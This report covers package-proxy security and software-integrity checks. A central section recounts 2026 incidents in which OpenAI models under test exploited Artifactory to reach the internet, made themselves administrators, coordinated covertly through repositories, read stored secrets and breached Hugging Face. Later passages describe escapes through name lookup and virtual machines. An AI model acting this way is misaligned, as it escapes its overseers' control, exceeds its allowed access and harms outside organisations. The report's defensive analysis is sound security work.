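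Cache poisoning means making a proxy store the wrong content under a trusted name. It lets one job attack every other job that requests that package, including jobs with access to model weights. As with the fake BoltDB module, the public copy looks clean. Discarding the attacking job's machine leaves the bad file on the proxy. If the attacker can also change the hash that the proxy gives out, only a hash recorded elsewhere will expose the substitution.

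Authentication errors let somebody pass as another user, and permission errors let a user do more than their account should allow. In one Nexus case described by Sonatype, the server checked the user's permission against one field of a request, then used a different field to decide what to create. Some of these errors only reveal the names of private packages, but others make an ordinary user an administrator, who can point the proxy at any server on the internet.

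A permission error can also make a read-only token ineffective. According to stack.watch, a Nexus flaw disclosed in July 2026 allowed accounts with only read access to upload packages to internal repositories in three formats, including Conda, which many scientists use to install Python software. Read-only tokens are still worth using, but they protect other jobs only if the server enforces the restriction.

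Sonatype found that users whose accounts an administrator had deleted could keep working in Nexus until their login session expired. JFrog disclosed a similar flaw in Artifactory five days later. In both products, an administrator responding to a theft could have deleted the thief's account and wrongly believed that this had ended the thief's access.

Another class of flaw, called path traversal, lets a user read or write files outside the intended folder. This can happen when a proxy unpacks an archive, because file names in an archive can include folder names, and a proxy that doesn't check them may write files to the wrong place. An attacker might overwrite another package or part of the proxy's own program. If the attacker overwrites the program, their code runs on the proxy, with its internet access and secrets.

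Unsafe parsing, where parsing means turning a file's contents into data a program can use, can have the same result. Deserialization, in which a program rebuilds its own internal objects from stored data, is a particularly risky form because it can run an attacker's code if the attacker supplied the data. According to one of JFrog's July advisories, a user with few permissions might be able to run code this way in the part of Artifactory that handles packages.

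### GitHub's study of three proxies

Michael Stepankin of GitHub Security Lab looked for security flaws in Artifactory, Nexus and Reposilite, a smaller open-source proxy for Java packages, and presented the results in November 2024. He concentrated on attacks in which someone publishes a specially made package to a public registry and the harm occurs only when a proxy fetches it. Automated scanners have great difficulty finding flaws of this kind, so he read the source code himself and then built demonstrations.

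GitHub reports at least one serious flaw in each product:

| Product | Fault | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Reposilite | Displayed package files as web pages at the same address as its administration page | A script in a package steals the password of a logged-in user who opens it |
| Reposilite | Unpacked documentation archives without checking the file names | An attacker overwrites files on the server and runs code there |
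| Reposilite | Did not check the location of a requested documentation file | An attacker reads other files on the server |
| Nexus 2 | Displayed package files as web pages, like Reposilite | A script in a package acts with the permissions of an administrator who opens it |
| Nexus 2 | Failed to protect its internal records about packages | An attacker runs code on the server |
| Artifactory | Interpreted some addresses differently from the upstream server | An attacker replaces a trusted package with another one |

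Stepankin's attack to run code on Nexus 2 at first required an account that could upload packages. He then worked out a way to do it without one, through a proxy repository that Nexus includes by default. He did not publish a harmful package on the live registry to test the entire attack.

The Artifactory flaw is CVE-2024-6915 (a CVE number identifies one publicly disclosed flaw). When Artifactory received an address written in a certain way, it took the package's name from the first part but forwarded the whole address upstream. Some upstream servers simplified the address before looking it up and returned a different package, which Artifactory then stored under the name it had taken from the first part.

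Stepankin demonstrated the flaw with two npm packages, `is-even` and `is-odd`. After the attack, anyone who requested `is-even` through Artifactory got `is-odd`. npm warned that the names did not match but installed the package anyway.

The attack worked only if the upstream registry simplified addresses in the way the attack required. In Stepankin's tests, npm and the Docker registry did, but PyPI and Maven Central, the main registry for Java, did not. A laboratory whose proxy used only PyPI would probably have been safe from this flaw, but adding npm to the same server would have exposed its JavaScript packages.

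JFrog rated the flaw critical and released a fix on 5 August, a week after GitHub Security Lab reported it (GitHub Security Lab, 2024). It advised customers who could not upgrade to turn off anonymous access or remove anonymous users' permission to add files to the cache. Neither step would necessarily have stopped an isolated job that had its own token.

Both kinds of problem have since recurred. In late 2025, Sonatype (2025) disclosed that an update to Nexus 3 had removed a security header, an instruction to the browser, from some user-uploaded files, once again allowing scripts in those files to run. In August 2026, JFrog disclosed two more cache-poisoning flaws in Artifactory, one of which could be exploited without an account.

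### JFrog's advisories in the summer of 2026

JFrog published 43 advisories about Artifactory between 27 July and 28 August 2026. It released 13 on 27 July, 25 on 12 August, four on 25 August and one on 28 August. It rated one critical, 17 high, 23 medium and two low.

The table below groups them by the type of weakness JFrog assigned and by the access its descriptions say an attacker needs.

| Type of flaw | No login | Account or role | Not stated | Total |
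|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication or permission error | 7 | 17 | 2 | 26 |
| Server-side request forgery | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Path traversal | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Exposed secrets | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cache poisoning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 29 | 6 | 43 |

More than half of the listed flaws are authentication or permission errors. Only six are request forgery flaws, although request forgery is the most obvious way across an isolation boundary. A laboratory that checked only where its proxy could connect would miss most of the listed flaws.

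Of the 29 flaws that require an account or role, 19 appear to need only an ordinary account or read access. The other ten require something less common, such as permission to publish packages. *CVE-2026-66014* (2026), from Croatia's national computer security team, CERT.hr, adds one more to the 19. Its rating shows that an account with few permissions is enough, a detail missing from JFrog's description. A job with a normal token might therefore have been able to use 28 of the 43 flaws, including the eight that need no login. That is an upper estimate for any one laboratory, since many of the flaws also depend on particular settings or package formats.

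The critical flaw, CVE-2026-82329, affected Artifactory in its default configuration and might have let anyone who could reach the server over the network become an administrator without logging in. The Hacker News (2026) gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10 and cites the security company watchTowr's finding that attackers were using it within days of the fix. CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 2 September, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). A firewall that keeps outsiders away from the proxy would have stopped those attackers, but not an isolated job that uses the proxy.

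stack.watch's *JFrog Artifactory* shows a second Artifactory flaw on CISA's list, a case of path traversal. *CVE-2026-66384* (2026), an entry in an index of exploited flaws, identifies it as one that lets a logged-in user write files outside the folder for cached Docker images. JFrog had rated it only medium. An administrator who dealt with the critical and high ratings first could have left it open while attackers were already using it.

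JFrog updates the servers it runs for customers, but organisations that host Artifactory themselves have to install each fix. A laboratory on the newest release line, 7.161, would have needed four upgrades in 33 days to stay up to date. JFrog fixed most of the flaws from 12 August only in lines 7.146 and 7.161, so a laboratory running 7.133 had to move to a newer line to get those fixes.

As of 22 November 2026, the latest flaw on JFrog's list was the critical one of 28 August. JFrog may have received reports of other flaws that it had not yet announced, so the gap does not show that people had stopped finding them.

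### Nexus had the same jump

Sonatype's product had a similar year. These are the numbers of flaws published each year, with 2026 counted up to late November:

| Year | Artifactory, by JFrog's list | Nexus, by stack.watch |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 6 |
| 2022 | 8 | 2 |
| 2023 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2 |
| 2026 | 44 | 42 |

The figures for earlier years are too low. stack.watch shows no Nexus flaws for 2024, although Stepankin's two Nexus 2 flaws have CVE numbers from that year. JFrog's list also leaves out some older flaws that never got a CVE number. One of these, which JFrog rated critical, let an unauthorised user send commands under another user's identity. But such gaps are far too small to explain the jump in 2026.

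The Nexus flaws were similar in kind. Of the 42, stack.watch labels ten as authorisation errors, six as flaws that let attackers run scripts in another user's browser, and five as request forgery. Others exposed secrets, including the signing keys for some repositories and the credentials Nexus uses to log in to upstream servers.

At least three of the year's Nexus flaws were critical. Sonatype's *Important security update for Nexus Repository users* describes two. One let certain logged-in users run code on the server. The other was a password built into the software, which could give an outsider control of the server, but only if an administrator had turned on an optional database connection. stack.watch lists a third, from November, which let people with disabled Nexus accounts sign in again through their organisation's single sign-on service.

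Unlike JFrog, Sonatype kept publishing advisories through the autumn. Its *Security Advisories* lists five new Nexus flaws for 2 September, four for 15 October and seven for 4 November.

### Worse software or more searching?

The evidence suggests that the jump came mainly from more people looking for flaws, rather than from both products getting worse in 2026. At least 34 of JFrog's 43 advisories list every release before the fix as affected. Sonatype traces one of its August flaws back to version 2.8.0, from the previous generation of Nexus. This suggests that most of the flaws were old and nobody had reported them, but it isn't conclusive, because companies sometimes list all earlier versions without testing them.

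Before 2026, the number of reported flaws depended on which products a few people chose to study. The security team at the tyre company Michelin reported seven of the eight Artifactory flaws published in 2022, and Apple's security team reported the other. Matthias Kaiser of Apple reported three of the eight published in 2024. If either team had studied another product, Artifactory would have had fewer published flaws but would have been no more secure.

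The timing of JFrog's first batch also fits, since it followed the July incident in which OpenAI's models used flaws in Artifactory. NCSC-NL's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), a Dutch government notice about the July fixes, links to OpenAI's account of the incident. The security company Intruder credits OpenAI with finding several of the flaws, but its description is machine-written, and JFrog does not name the finders in its advisories.

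That incident cannot explain the whole increase, because Sonatype had already disclosed ten Nexus flaws in 2026 before its July batch, compared with two in all of 2025. GitHub says its database of security flaws is receiving more reports than ever, so the rise goes well beyond package proxies.

Some of the increase may come from JFrog announcing older fixes. It fixed one of the July flaws in version 7.133.6, but didn't fix most of the others affecting the same release line until 7.133.27. The fix in 7.133.6 had probably been available for some time before customers learned what it was for.

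Installing new releases fixes known flaws but occasionally introduces others. Three of JFrog's 43 flaws, including the cache-poisoning flaw that required no login, affect only the 7.161 line. An update also caused the missing security header in Nexus.

A low count of published flaws in earlier years was therefore not good evidence that a proxy was safe. JFrog published no Artifactory flaws in 2025. If its later lists of affected versions are right, a laboratory that had installed every update by the end of that year was still running a proxy with about thirty flaws that JFrog had not yet announced.

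## The 2026 incidents in AI test environments

OpenAI ran its own Artifactory server in 2026, and models that OpenAI was training and testing found some of the flaws JFrog did not yet know about. Between May and July, the models misused the server to reach the internet, and in July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and used accounts on several other outside services.

### The research environment

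OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. Some jobs had no internet access or tools, while others needed a browser or extra packages. Some could also view web pages through a web cache, a service that centrally restricted what they could reach. In the hacking tests, OpenAI intended to allow network access only for installing packages through Artifactory (OpenAI, 2026).

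OpenAI designed the controls partly to trace network activity to a particular model. The shared Artifactory credential made this harder because many jobs used the same identity. OpenAI describes it as a reader credential, but agents could use it to leave files on the server without exploiting any flaw. Jobs that were supposed to be separate could therefore exchange information through the package service.

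The July incident involved ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking work, so safety depended more on containment.

### Warning signs before July

OpenAI's investigators later found that an agent first wrote a file to the server on 20 April. Jobs were meant to download packages from the server, so an alert for stored files that didn't come from a registry could have prompted someone to ask what the job was doing. At that stage, they might have found a harmless mistake.

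In late May, an internal team saw much more serious signs. An agent was communicating through the server, and models were reaching the internet without permission. Responders could have concluded that the isolation had failed without knowing which flaw was involved. They could have cut the server's internet connection and searched its log for requests to anything other than a package registry. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the communication between agents or its significance.

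On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which services answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice, but the reason may be that scanning a network looks normal in a hacking test. The responders needed to know whether the scan had stayed inside the assigned target, and they had already found that it involved a shared service. Agents had also created two administrator accounts on Artifactory the evening before. Checking the server's list of administrators against the people who were supposed to be on it would have revealed them.

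### The outage and the restart

Agent activity overloaded the server late on 4 July and made it unavailable. When responders inspected it on 5 July, they found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories, and added programs that could run commands. Somebody other than OpenAI's staff had administrator control. The outage alone would not have shown this, because too many jobs installing software at once can also overload a package server.

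As a result, the responders could no longer trust the server's packages, settings or credentials. They also had a reason to find out where the server had been connecting, and its earlier requests might have led them to the internet access in May.

OpenAI took the server offline that day, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after responders opened a security incident. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions it knew about and limited the requests agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog.

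These repairs dealt with the way agents had become administrators, but the new server still connected the test machines to the internet. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on 6 July. Even when a block works, failed attempts show that something is still trying to reach the internet. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, after the rebuilt server had held for just under 47 hours.

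### The alert of 19 July

The main intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when its monitoring tool flagged unusual identity requests from Artifactory's accounts. A package server has a narrow function, so such requests are a good sign that someone else is using its accounts. Responders should also check what else those accounts can access.

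Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also took over the machine running Artifactory.

Containment began in earnest early on 20 July. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to communicate. Responders also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, which helped the companies establish that they were investigating the same attack.

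Finding every running copy of the models took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down all work with the internal model family most responsible for the intrusion. But they later found another saved version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Repairs by late August

In its research clusters, OpenAI first paused model runs that could run code or use internet tools. It then restored a more limited way to run code and reviewed the remaining workloads one by one. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of cyber-related workloads were still on hold.

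OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists its repairs under "Changes made", but its descriptions show that several were unfinished:

| Area | In place | Under way or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | Artifactory removed from the research container environment | |
| Sandboxes | Virtual machines required for high-risk and untrusted model code | Stronger sandboxes for workloads that run such code |
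| Network | Two independent layers around those jobs, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster | Narrower outbound access across all research clusters |
| Supporting services | | Isolating, restricting or replacing the services that jobs can still reach |
| Shutdown | Staff who receive a severe alert can stop a run, and must pause it if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | A company-wide tool for stopping evaluations by type, and automatic shutdown if nobody responds |

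A virtual machine has its own operating system, whereas containers on one machine normally share the host's kernel, so code that escapes from a container can more easily put neighbouring jobs at risk. The two network layers serve a similar purpose, because an attacker who defeats the sandbox's restrictions still has to get past the cluster's.

OpenAI also extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. These monitors had not run on the July tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising the behaviour involved, so they may do less well on unfamiliar behaviour.

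### The repairs under test

On 20 September, an internal model used a misconfigured name-lookup service to get limited internet access during training. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the access within 15 minutes and a person soon began reviewing it. The automatic stop failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

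Detection was far quicker than in July, but shutdown was still too slow. The July models had gone from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, so a delay of two and a half hours could matter a great deal. OpenAI responded by adding blocks at two independent layers, restricting name lookups to approved addresses, and abandoning further training of that model.

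OpenAI paused its frontier training after this escape and resumed it on 1 October, according to the statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). On 23 October, the company announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had strengthened its containment measures and used its strongest models to attack them. Frontier models now train without live internet access and practise browsing on stored web pages.

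Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the environment still has several outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. When OpenAI had its own agents attack these services, the agents found flaws in almost all of them that gave limited forms of internet access. OpenAI says it has since patched the software and tightened the network restrictions.

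According to its more reassuring public statement, the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. Both accounts can be true, but the public one depends on the monitors and on somebody stopping the run in time.

That repair was also incomplete, because the testing agents escaped from virtual machines too. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI has disclosed and fixed flaws in several virtual-machine products. Outside evaluators have not verified every fix, according to Diario TI. OpenAI has set aside computing power for continuous testing of this kind. The results are now part of the safety case, the argument the company must make before it allows frontier training or evaluation.

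### Vendor, models or network

OpenAI's first account of the July incident prominently featured a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the vendor, but OpenAI did not name the affected product until 28 July, a week later. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, argues that outsiders needed such details to understand what had happened. Until the product was named, other laboratories could not tell whether they used it, although naming it before JFrog had a fix could have helped attackers.

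JFrog confirmed that models had exploited its product. The Hacker News quotes JFrog's technology chief, Yoav Landman, as saying that a flaw found by a model is "a gift to attackers" if it then goes unpatched for weeks. He is right that speed matters, but quick patching could not have prevented the July escape because no patch existed. It could have helped on 19 July, when agents used an already published Linux flaw to take over the machine running Artifactory.

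Artifactory's flaws also cannot explain incidents elsewhere. In July, Anthropic disclosed that a package its model had published during a misconfigured test ran on 15 outside systems, according to Anadolu Agency. This shows that packages can also spread harm from a test environment to outside systems. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

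There is a good case for blaming the models' conduct. Nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face, and some agents recognised that doing so was wrong and declined to take part. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing systems outside their task. The test itself also made the problem worse. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed through Artifactory.

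Better training and instructions should therefore help. In OpenAI's later experiments, running ExploitGym with the instructions and software used in its products could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But if one run in ten would otherwise make an attempt, a laboratory with 20,000 runs should still expect about 20 attempts after a hundredfold reduction. In July, the agents shared what they found, so a single success could help many others. A containment system for hacking tests has to work when a model misbehaves, because the tests are meant to find out what the model can do.

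The network design explains more of what happened afterwards. Agents found another way through Artifactory soon after OpenAI blocked the first, and once Artifactory was gone, a model got out through name lookup. OpenAI's own testing agents then found weaknesses in services for logging and authentication. Each of these services was reachable from an isolated machine and had a connection further out. A laboratory that replaced Artifactory with another company's proxy and changed nothing else would keep the same weakness.

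Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically separating data centres from the internet would require research teams at sites around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify it (Lowyat.NET, *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*). His objection applies to the laboratory's whole operation and is weaker for a small set of hacking tests that could run on separate machines.

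None of these explanations accounts for the delay. Axios concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and the dates support that. The company had evidence of unauthorised internet access more than six weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, responders knew which evaluation was involved and which server it was misusing. Stopping that evaluation and keeping the server offline until they understood the May findings would probably have prevented the attack, even with the flaws in Artifactory still undiscovered.

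## Checking where a package came from and that it is unchanged

When models gave themselves administrator accounts on OpenAI's Artifactory server in June 2026, every package on it became suspect, because an administrator can replace stored files. The simplest way for a machine installing a package to detect a replacement is to compare the file's hash with one recorded earlier.

### Hashes and who supplies them

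Suppose an intruder controls a laboratory's proxy and alters its copy of vLLM 0.29.0, whose source code has a hash starting with `c03feb07`. pip normally checks a file against the hash on the project page, but the proxy supplies both the page and the file. The intruder can replace the hash on the page with the altered file's hash, and pip's check will pass. GitHub's researcher gives this warning about Artifactory, saying that checksums do not protect the client if someone has tampered with them on the server.

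Now suppose an engineer had earlier made a lockfile on a machine that downloaded directly from PyPI, and saved it with the project's code. The lockfile contains the original hash, which the intruder cannot change from the proxy. PyPI uses SHA-256 hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so the installer rejects the altered file.

The recorded hashes have to be independent of the proxy. If the engineer generates the lockfile through the proxy after a package has been altered, the lockfile records the altered file's hash and later checks will accept only that file, as happened with `go.sum` and the fake BoltDB module. A job that can write to both the proxy and the code repository can change both the package and its recorded hash. If a package has to be built on the machine, its build tools need recorded hashes too.

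Independent hashes also help with recovery. After a takeover like the one at OpenAI, responders can compare each stored package's hash with the hashes in the lockfiles of the projects that use it, and keep the packages that match.

A matching hash still doesn't identify who made the file. As Kalu and Davis put it, checksums verify content but not origin.

### What a dishonest mirror can do with signed packages

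A digital signature also identifies the signer. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. A mirror only copies signed files and has no private key, so it cannot forge a package. But *A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) showed that a mirror can still do harm with genuine packages.

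The University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers* studied ten package managers, mostly for Linux, and assumed an attacker who could answer a client's requests but had no signing key. Such an attacker could still keep old packages, which often have known security flaws. In a replay attack, the mirror serves an old, correctly signed version to someone installing the package for the first time. In a freeze attack, it keeps serving the same package list after a fix has come out, so the client never learns about the fix. According to the paper, the client is fooled because it can tell that the list has a valid signature, but not that the list is old.

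How much a mirror can do depends on what the distributor signs:

| What the distributor signs | What a dishonest mirror can still do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Serve any file it likes |
| Each package | Serve old versions, hide updates and, in some clients, add an unwanted package to an installation |
| Each package's description, including its dependencies | Serve old versions from different dates, or hide updates |
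| One top-level file with the hashes of all the lists | Serve a complete old copy of the repository, or hide updates |
| The same top-level file, with a date check and an expiry time | Hide updates until the file expires |

Two of the clients, YUM and urpmi, never compared the dependency list they received with the one inside the signed package. A mirror could therefore add a vulnerable package to the list, and the client would install it alongside whatever the user requested. All ten clients also accepted an endless download that could fill the disk, which signatures do not prevent.

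The researchers easily became operators of official mirrors for five Linux distributions. They invented a company with a fictitious administrator, rented a server for $200 a month and applied to all five, which accepted. Military and government computers were among those that connected to the mirrors. From 13 days of traffic on one mirror, the researchers estimated that an attacker could compromise or crash hundreds to thousands of machines a week.

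The maintainers were already fixing these flaws when the study came out, so it doesn't describe today's Linux systems. The attacks still apply to an internal proxy whose index pages are unsigned. A compromised proxy could leave a security fix off vLLM's project page. If an engineer then updated the lockfile through that proxy, the hashes would all match because every listed file would be genuine, and the engineer would believe the lockfile was current.

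### The Update Framework

The Update Framework, usually called TUF, is a design for software repositories that answers these attacks. It divides the signing among four roles, each with its own file, described in The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata*:

| Role | What its file contains | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The trusted keys for every role, and how many must sign | One stolen key changing who is trusted, if the role needs several signatures |
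| Targets | The hash and size of each package | Altered or invented packages |
| Snapshot | The current version of every targets file | Combining lists from different dates |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot file | Hiding updates for long |

Every file expires, and the timestamp file expires quickly, for example after one day. If a malicious proxy keeps sending Monday's timestamp file to hide a fix released on Tuesday, the client rejects the file once it expires and reports an error. The client also records the newest version it has received and rejects anything older.

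The roles have separate keys because some keys are easier to steal. A server has to sign the timestamp file repeatedly, so the timestamp key stays online. An intruder who steals only that key can keep renewing an old snapshot to hide updates, but cannot add a malicious package, because that requires the targets key. The repository can keep its other keys offline and require, say, three of five people to sign a change to the root file.

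TUF suits a proxy because the proxy only has to relay the signed files. It is less convenient for a mirror that staff fill once a week, since a one-day timestamp would expire long before the next delivery. Staff would have to bring in new timestamp files daily or accept a longer expiry time, which would let someone hide an update for longer.

PyPI has planned to adopt TUF for over a decade. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) sets out the design, but its status in February 2026 was still "accepted", not "final". Bandwidth has been one obstacle for registries this busy. *Mercury* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos, 2017) found that existing protection against old versions would make each user download lists two to three times the size of an average package, and proposed a method that needs less bandwidth.

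People also disagree about whether defending against this threat is worth the effort. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular re-signing the most controversial part of the design and the threat behind it "pretty narrow". In a forum thread on the plan, *PEP 458*, a member of Python's security response team objected that nobody was known to have corrupted PyPI's data in a way that TUF would detect, whereas people uploaded malicious packages every day that were "legitimate" according to the registry's records. That is a fair description of PyPI, but the objection is weaker for a laboratory whose own proxy has had hostile administrators.

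### Go's public log of hashes

According to McCann, Go's public checksum database holds the expected hash of every public module version, and Go's installation tool checks each download against that hash. The database is an append-only log, so its operator can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones without leaving evidence.

The log would be of little use if every client had to download all of it. Suppose it has 2²⁵ entries, or about 33.6 million. The operator hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many. After 25 rounds of pairing, one hash remains, called the root, which the operator signs.

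To prove that an entry is in the log, the server sends 25 hashes, one for each round. The client combines the entry's hash with the first of these, hashes the result, combines that with the next, and so on through all 25. If the final hash matches the signed root, the entry is in the log. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 800 bytes, while a list of all the entries' hashes would take more than a gigabyte. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof.

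A similar proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged. To give one laboratory a different hash from everyone else, the operator would have to maintain two conflicting logs, and anyone who compared the logs' signed roots would discover this. An isolated machine could receive these proofs through its proxy without trusting the proxy, because an altered proof would not produce the signed root.

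Like `go.sum`, the log protects harmful and good modules alike from undetected changes, and McCann notes that it includes whatever attackers publish. Boost Security's *Don't Go with the flaw* describes this as "integrity, not trust".

### Sigstore, attestations and the SLSA levels

PyPI has disabled support for signatures made with PGP, an older system in which each developer manages a long-lived key. Trail of Bits, a company that worked on the replacement, says in *Attestations* (2024) that the new attestations are easier to use, that PyPI itself can verify them, and that they can link a package to its source.

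The replacement uses Sigstore, an open-source signing service, which spares publishers from storing a key:

1. The project's build process proves its identity to Sigstore, using the same kind of identity token as trusted publishing.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and soon expires.
3. The build process signs the package's hash, along with a statement about the build.
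4. Sigstore records the signature in Rekor, a public append-only log like Go's.
5. Anyone can later check the signature, the identity and the log entry.

The statement about the build is called provenance. On PyPI, it includes the source repository and commit, details of the build process, and the date of the log entry, according to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. The usual format comes from SLSA, which also defines levels for how well a build service protects the record.

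SLSA's current scale for builds has three levels. Level 1 requires provenance to exist, but anyone with access to the build could have forged it. At Level 2, a hosted build service has to generate and sign the provenance. At Level 3, the service must also stop one build from influencing another, and must keep its signing key away from the project's own build steps. The Level 3 rules are meant to exclude the kind of shared cache through which an attacker got into TanStack's release process. (Some papers, including McCann's, still describe an older scale with four levels.)

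None of the levels rates the code itself. A project can build a harmful program at Level 3.

### How many packages have attestations

PyPI introduced attestations in November 2024, when just over 5% of its 360 most-downloaded projects were already publishing them, according to Sigstore. Later estimates vary widely because they measure different things. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of uploads that year included an attestation. But projects that release often account for more uploads and are more likely to have automated the process.

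Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, checked the latest release of each package on PyPI, npm, RubyGems and crates.io (Rust's registry). They found attestations or similar records for only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found signed provenance for 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. The samples include only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, which excludes the many abandoned ones. A laboratory that rejected every package without signed provenance would lose roughly half of even the popular, active npm packages.

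### What gets through a proxy, and which clients check it

Kalu and Davis argue that a registry's protections, such as login rules and audit logs, do not travel with a package to a proxy or an air-gapped network, but that signatures can. Signatures only help if the proxy passes them on and the client checks them.

| Check | Does the evidence reach an isolated machine? | Does the client check it by default? |
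|---|---|---|
| Hash in a lockfile | Yes, with the project's own files | Yes, if the lockfile contains hashes |
| Go's checksum database | Yes, if the proxy relays the proofs | Yes, for public modules |
| npm's registry signature | Only if the proxy keeps it in the package's index data | No, it takes a separate command |
| Attestation on PyPI or npm | Only if the proxy also relays the registry's attestation service | No |
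| PGP signature on Maven Central | Yes, if the proxy fetches the separate signature file | No |

PyPI serves attestations separately from package files, so a proxy that copies only project pages and packages omits them. An administrator should check whether attestations are available through the proxy by trying to download one on an isolated machine.

A proxy that merges several sources has to write a new index page covering all of them, and a signature on one of the original pages does not cover the new one. Signatures on individual packages still work after the merge, but TUF's signed lists do not, unless the proxy also offers each source separately.

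npm's command for checking signatures, `npm audit signatures`, examines packages that are already on the machine. By then, any install scripts that npm allowed have run. It is useful for finding a bad package afterwards, but a laboratory that wants to keep one out has to check at the proxy or before installation.

### Refusing a release with weaker evidence

The package manager pnpm, an alternative to npm, has had an optional setting since November 2025 that refuses a release if an earlier release of the same package had stronger evidence of its origin. This is meant to catch releases published with a stolen token, since the thief will usually upload files directly, without the attestation that the project's build process normally adds.

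Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on 12 documented attacks with stolen credentials, 10 on npm and 2 on PyPI. It would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, including both malicious versions of the JavaScript library axios from March 2026. It would have missed LiteLLM's March releases on PyPI because the project had not published attestations before the attack, so there was nothing to compare those releases with. In a larger census of npm attacks, only 17.5% of the affected packages had any such evidence beforehand.

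The rule is also easy to get around. It checks only that evidence is present, so an attacker can satisfy it by adding provenance from their own repository. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have gotten 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule this way or by changing the package's registered publisher.

The rule also causes false alarms. With it on, pnpm 10 could not install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of those failures came from one release, version 6.3.1 of semver, a package for comparing version numbers. A maintainer had published that release by hand in 2023 to bring a security fix to users of an older version, and the rule blocked it because publishing by hand looked like an attack.

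A stricter check requires the package to come from the expected repository and build process. This catches provenance from the attacker's own repository, and it would have caught the stray hyphen in the records of LiteLLM's October image. But the check should not compare the signer's full identity, because that often includes the name of a branch or release tag. When Santos-Grueiro compared full identities, 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases set off an alert. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced this to 13.9%.

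### Rebuilding the package

All these checks assume that nobody tampered with the build. To test that, someone else has to build the package from its public source and compare the result with the published file. If an attacker inserted code during the build, as in the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, the two will differ.

Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from source automatically. Their program finds the source code, guesses the build tools and runs the standard build commands. It doesn't use the project's own release process, because an attacker might have changed it. They counted a package as verified if the rebuilt and published files were identical or differed only in things that don't affect what runs, such as dates and documentation.

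These are the results for packages without attestations:

| Registry | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Matched, as a share of all those tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

Even these shares are generous, because the researchers left out packages with no link to a public repository.

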